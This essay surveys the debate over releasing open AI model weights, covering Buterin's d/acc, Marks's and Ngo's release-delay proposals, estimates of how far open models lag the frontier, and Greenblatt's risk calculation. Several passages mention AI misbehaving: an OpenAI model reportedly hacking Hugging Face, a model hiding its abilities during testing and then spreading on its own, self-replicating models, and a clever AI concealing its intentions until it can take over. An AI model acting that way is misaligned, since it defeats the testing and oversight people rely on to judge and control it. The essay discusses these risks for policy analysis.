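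In the essay, Buterin praises open-source vaccines and wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead work on connecting brains to computers. He is much more tentative about AI models, asking whether people might accept a ban on extremely advanced AI research if it came with "mandating open source for those models that are not banned", which would reduce the profit motive and make access more equal.

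Buterin also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, as some opponents of a world AI authority hoped. He called this an "inherently unstable equilibrium" and cited Ethereum, where developers had tried to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45% only because of that deliberate effort. Once AIs are stronger than humans and can improve themselves, nobody may be able to reduce a leader's dominance. Even a stable balance of superintelligent AIs might leave humans as something like pets.

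In a 2024 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained how a small lead could become decisive. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a developer 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth speeds up as AI gets better, the lead widens. For example, if each AI improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, a 10% lead grows to 83% by the time the second-best AI is five times as capable as when it started. Publishing the leader's weights would briefly close the gap, but the leader has no obligation to publish the next set.

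### The 2025 sequel

Buterin admitted that the most compelling criticism of the first essay had come from the AI safety community, which argued that defences might take decades to build while superintelligence might arrive in about five years. Buterin's *d/acc*, published in January 2025, therefore considered how to slow down the dangerous technology.

Buterin's first choice was legal liability, mainly for users, because they decide what an AI does. Many users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so companies that build models or offer them as a service might have to share the liability. Buterin also suggested making owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hacks that equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give owners a reason to improve their security.

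People often object that holding developers and service providers liable works badly for open models, which anyone can alter and run privately. Buterin thought the problem manageable, partly because the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. One idea in the sequel does favour release. Buterin thought the law could reasonably "tax" control, so that a company that keeps control of what it builds owes more to society than one that gives control away. An opponent of release would see this as backwards, because a developer would owe less for making its model impossible to recall.

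If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt itself. The scheme would not cover consumer computers, so people could still run any released model small enough for a laptop.

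Buterin called both measures temporary stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. His position differs from the usual case for open weights. Someone can share his fear of concentrated power and still want to slow everyone's AI development.

### Would open weights spread power?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, liked the aims of d/acc but worried that AI might naturally work against them. Dai thought it easier to build an AI that manipulates people than one that protects them from manipulation. Manipulation can be measured by whether the person did what was intended, while protection requires understanding what counts as a good reason for someone to change their mind.

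Dai also doubted that decentralisation would last. As a company hires more people, the work of coordinating them grows faster than the company does, which limits its size. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI would weaken this limit. Copies of one AI could run much larger parts of an economy without the quarrels and misunderstandings of a human workforce. If so, publishing weights might help whoever can run the most copies.

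*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, another response to Buterin, observed that much so-called open technology is "centralised production decentralised consumption". Anybody can own a solar panel, but only a large organisation can manufacture one. Model weights fit this description well. A person who downloads them can use and modify the model, but training its successor takes the chips, data and staff of a large company or a state, so the public receives each new model only if its developer chooses to release it.

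DeepSeek's V3 model seems to weaken this objection, but few organisations could have repeated the work, even for the $6 million that Buterin's sequel cites as the model's training cost. That figure is far below what Seger and colleagues had estimated for a frontier model in 2023, but it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

Computing power also matters after training. Buterin noted that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shift more of the computation from training to use, since they reason for longer before answering. If two groups have the same weights but one has a hundred times as many chips, that group can run a hundred times as many copies, or let each copy think for much longer.

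Releasing weights limits some kinds of power. Once someone has a model's weights, the company that made it can't cut off their access, read their private questions, or secretly change how their copy answers. Rival firms can offer the same model and compete on price, and a small country can run it without asking a foreign company for permission. These protections against the abuse of an existing model are worth having for someone who fears Buterin's five-person board, but they don't stop that board from building a better model and keeping it to itself.

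## Releasing weights only behind the frontier, and what changed after Llama 3 and DeepSeek

Companies that keep their best models private are usually ahead of anyone who relies on published weights. Because of this lead, some people in AI safety hoped open models could circulate freely as long as stronger closed models were available to guard against them.

### Marks's proposal

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks imagined a scenario in which the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one. In this scenario, the closed model is in use throughout the economy, where it monitors for attacks, and the open model isn't capable enough to do serious damage undetected.

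Marks based the plan on responsible disclosure, the computer-security practice of warning affected parties and allowing time for repair before publishing a flaw. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it announced the flaw without enough detail for others to copy the attack, and gave people 90 days to stop using SHA-1. Marks would treat a dangerous ability in an AI model in much the same way:

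1. **Evaluate.** Testers look for serious new harms that release would make possible. They get every tool that users would have, so they can fine-tune the model and combine it with the best closed model.
2. **Disclose.** The testers report what they find to people who can act on it, such as the government or the affected companies.
3. **Strengthen defences.** If the model writes expert phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, someone first has to supply a free tool that detects them. If it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA without screening their orders have to start screening or close.
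4. **Release.** The developer may publish the weights once somebody certifies that society can withstand everyone having them.

Marks did not specify who would test and certify models. Llama 2 would have passed at once, because Marks thought it made no significant new harm possible. A model that could explain how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would never pass.

An AI developer could not set a deadline as Google could. If the defence takes ten years to build, the weights stay private for ten years. Without a deadline, everyone else is under no pressure to hurry, so Marks suggested fining companies that neglect their part of the work.

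Marks endorsed the plan only about 50%, mainly from doubt that testers would find all the dangers, since millions of users would have the same tools and far more time. A released model might also become dangerous later, when users can combine it with a newer, stronger closed model.

One commenter objected that the plan would effectively ban future open models, even those far behind the frontier. Nobody can show that a model allows no new harm when the tests have to cover every possible modification. Small teams couldn't afford the tests, and nobody would have much reason to certify a model as safe. Marks replied that the rule would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That addresses the problem for small teams, but the standard of proof would still be impossible to meet. Marks didn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and without that the plan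 would amount to a ban.

Marks had already conceded that the plan is a ban "with extra steps" if models become catastrophically dangerous within a few years and society can't repair its weaknesses in time. If the danger comes slowly, as many supporters of open models expect, most models would pass. Marks saw this as a strength, since each camp would get the policy it wanted if its forecasts proved right.

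### Ngo's fixed waiting period

Richard Ngo adapted the idea in July 2024. Ngo wanted open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, and thought no rule was needed yet because they already did. If open models looked likely to catch up, Ngo would make developers wait for a fixed period before publishing weights. During that period, people could use the model, perhaps through an API, to improve their defences.

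Ngo fixed the length of the delay because red tape and special interests could drag out an open-ended process. The disadvantage is that the weights come out on schedule even if the defences aren't ready. This could matter a great deal if, as Ngo predicted in the same thread, attackers gain more from AI than defenders in the long run because human bodies stay about as vulnerable as they are now. Ngo worried less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions, a danger that a year's wait would do little to reduce.

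### How long the lag is

Both plans depend on the frontier lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured it several times. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured it for hacking skills, and *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, measures it for 17 tests. The table also includes rough judgements by Marks, Ngo and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

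| Date | Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Marks's judgement | about 20 months |
| July 2024 | Ngo's judgement | 1 to 2 years |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | about 1 year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
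| July 2026 | AISI, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Alexander's judgement | about 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the apparent contradiction between Epoch AI's figures for 2023 and 2024 comes from differences in method. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The 2025 study combined many tests into one index and averaged the lag over the whole range of scores. It also counted an open model as caught up once the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, which favours open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, its 2026 estimate rose from four months to six.

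Marks's estimate of 20 months was therefore reasonable, and possibly too short. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 2 on tests from that period. It scored 39.9, while a later version of GPT-3.5, the model Marks had compared it with, scored 75.7.

Analysts disagree about the trend since then. Cloutier and colleagues found that with each new kind of model, the time open developers take to match the first closed example roughly halves. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, while the newsletter Interconnects described it in May 2026 as steady at about six months. The private tests deserve some extra weight, because developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. But they may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run Chinese models through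 outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. All the estimates for 2026 fall between four and ten months, at most half the gap Marks assumed.

A six-month lag might be long enough to repair some software. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Biological defences take much longer than six months to build.

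Marks also assumed that the leading closed model would behave well. In 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In this one incident, a closed model was used in the attack and an open model in the defense, the reverse of the roles Marks had given them.

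The lag could also shrink because closed developers become more careful. A commenter on Marks's post pointed out that the guards would lose their advantage if those developers paused over safety concerns while open models kept improving. The concern became practical in July 2026, when 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A slowdown that covered only closed models would weaken the protection Marks was counting on.

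### Llama 3.1, DeepSeek and American restraint

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. On Epoch AI's index it was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini about seven weeks later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had argued that nothing could make open weights safe, wrote, "The horse has left the barn." Ngo's thread reached LessWrong about a week after the release and still described a lag of a year or two as "the status quo". That was fair compared with GPT-4, but the lag had just disappeared on Epoch AI's index.

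Governments did not intervene. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill set many safety advocates against supporters of open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In a July 2024 report ordered by President Biden, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open weights for dangers but not to restrict them yet.

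That left voluntary restraint by the companies. In 2023, asking for this had seemed useful because Meta was the obvious company to ask. Then DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that R1 reached several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's closed model o1-preview first reached them. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Even so, R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier and then release the weights.

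The LessWrong analysis also measured the lag with only Chinese open models included. Leaving out the others made the lag notably longer before Llama 3.1 but has made almost no difference since. If every Western company had stopped publishing weights in mid-2024, the public would apparently have had models about as strong as those it got, though the effect of stopping might have been larger because Chinese developers learned from Western releases. Meta did eventually change course. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Chinese companies continued to publish their models' weights.

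Restraint by American companies can still delay the release of dangerous weights. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. But keeping dangerous weights private for longer than this lag requires China's cooperation or a way to slow its developers.

### Greenblatt's calculation

By mid-2025, the models that opponents of release had warned about seemed close. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered what would happen if developers published the weights of such models.

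Greenblatt estimated that releasing these models' weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if the models stayed closed and well guarded. This is an average, since in most years release would kill nobody, but occasionally it would lead to a pandemic that killed millions. Greenblatt thought release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

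Greenblatt doesn't multiply these figures, but 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, which is less than the 100,000 total. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic has to kill 100 million people. Either is possible. Greenblatt noted that a few extreme disasters account for much of the expected harm, and that publicity about one attack could inspire others. Still, the estimate depends mostly on a guess about how many competent bioterrorists there are.

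Greenblatt thought this harm would outweigh the ordinary benefits of open weights. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the harm comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights would add that much to the economy. But Greenblatt also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected open weights to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt therefore thought release was probably beneficial on balance.

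Greenblatt also doesn't calculate how small a reduction in takeover risk would offset the deaths from a year of release. A toll of 100,000 is 0.00125% of the world's eight billion people, so if a takeover would kill everyone, lowering its probability from 30% to 29.99875% would save as many lives in expectation. Even if the estimate of bioweapon deaths were ten times too low, the required reduction would be only 0.0125 percentage points. The verdict therefore depends on whether release lowers the risk of takeover at all. If release raises that risk even slightly, it increases expected deaths from both bioweapons and takeover.

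The evidence on that question is thin. Greenblatt didn't try to justify the claim in full, and accepted that open weights also help outsiders build more powerful AI. A commenter on Marks's post, together with Peter Barnett, had earlier skimmed summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2. They judged that about seven did more for safety than for capabilities, five did the opposite, and eight favoured neither. This small sample leans slightly towards safety, but the count doesn't measure how much any of the papers mattered.

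Greenblatt expected releasing weights to become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt was less certain about models that sped up the development of new bioweapons, but thought they would probably be too dangerous to release as well, and also opposed releases that would reveal important technical advances to rivals. The threshold for AI research may be close, so Greenblatt's argument could favour release for only a short time. Willison reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI and that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, has designed a chip, though neither fact measures the speed of algorithmic progress.

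Greenblatt did not want to campaign for release, because it would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But Greenblatt also thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against release at this level of capability, because they would be putting a lot of effort into fighting something that probably helps them. Greenblatt didn't think it was worth fighting early releases to set a precedent for later ones, and preferred to press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the results. Greenblatt also wanted them to filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and to support stricter screening of DNA orders, which could remove most of the risk for now.

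Some commenters thought Greenblatt had overstated the benefits. One, who had found hardly any safety research on DeepSeek's large models, argued that developers could keep large models private and publish small ones. Small models would become dangerous later, the commenter said, and it would be easier to remove their knowledge of biology. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters, and that models of this size can come close to the frontier.

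Others thought the harms had been misjudged. One doubted that many terrorists want to maximise deaths, since nobody carries out the many simpler plans available. Greenblatt answered that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities. Another commenter argued that COVID-19 had made societies more reactive, and that a wave of bioterrorism could do the same just when governments needed to make good decisions about AI. This objection is more damaging than the others because it concerns the risk of takeover itself, as does the suggestion that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, get released, and then spread on its own.

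### The position in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict them. The copy NVIDIA hosts has 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Google. OpenAI and Google had joined by 3 August, when Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI.

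The signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The arguments were familiar on the forums, but many of the companies making them had money at stake. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gains when many customers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Artzi also said plainly that open models threaten the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI, and admitted that academics, Artzi included, depend on open models for their research.

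Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, because in biology attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

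Mandatory testing is close to the first step of Marks's plan and faces the same objection. Amodei didn't say what should happen to an open model that fails, so Alexander found the statement ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so if developers can't publish models that fail, the tests could soon rule out the strongest open models.

According to Alexander, most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights. Alexander knew of none that had made opposition central to its work, though a few had proposed policies that would make open models impossible as a side effect. Alexander was also neutral, and argued that voters resent preparing for a disaster but overreact after a small one, so safety advocates should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning. An AI takeover is one such danger, because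 a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Hackers and terrorists would probably cause smaller disasters first, and governments would then ban open weights without any help from the safety community.

Alexander admitted that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so the first AI-assisted attack might already be a huge one. He doesn't address the models people have already downloaded, which they would keep after a ban on new releases. Waiting for a small disaster before imposing a ban is therefore safe only if none of those models can cause a large one.

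The evidence that the safety community as a whole has changed its mind since 2023 consists of individual posts, chiefly Greenblatt's and Alexander's, and the people who wrote them may not be typical of the community. Some safety advocates clearly haven't changed their minds. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web in August 2026 that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.
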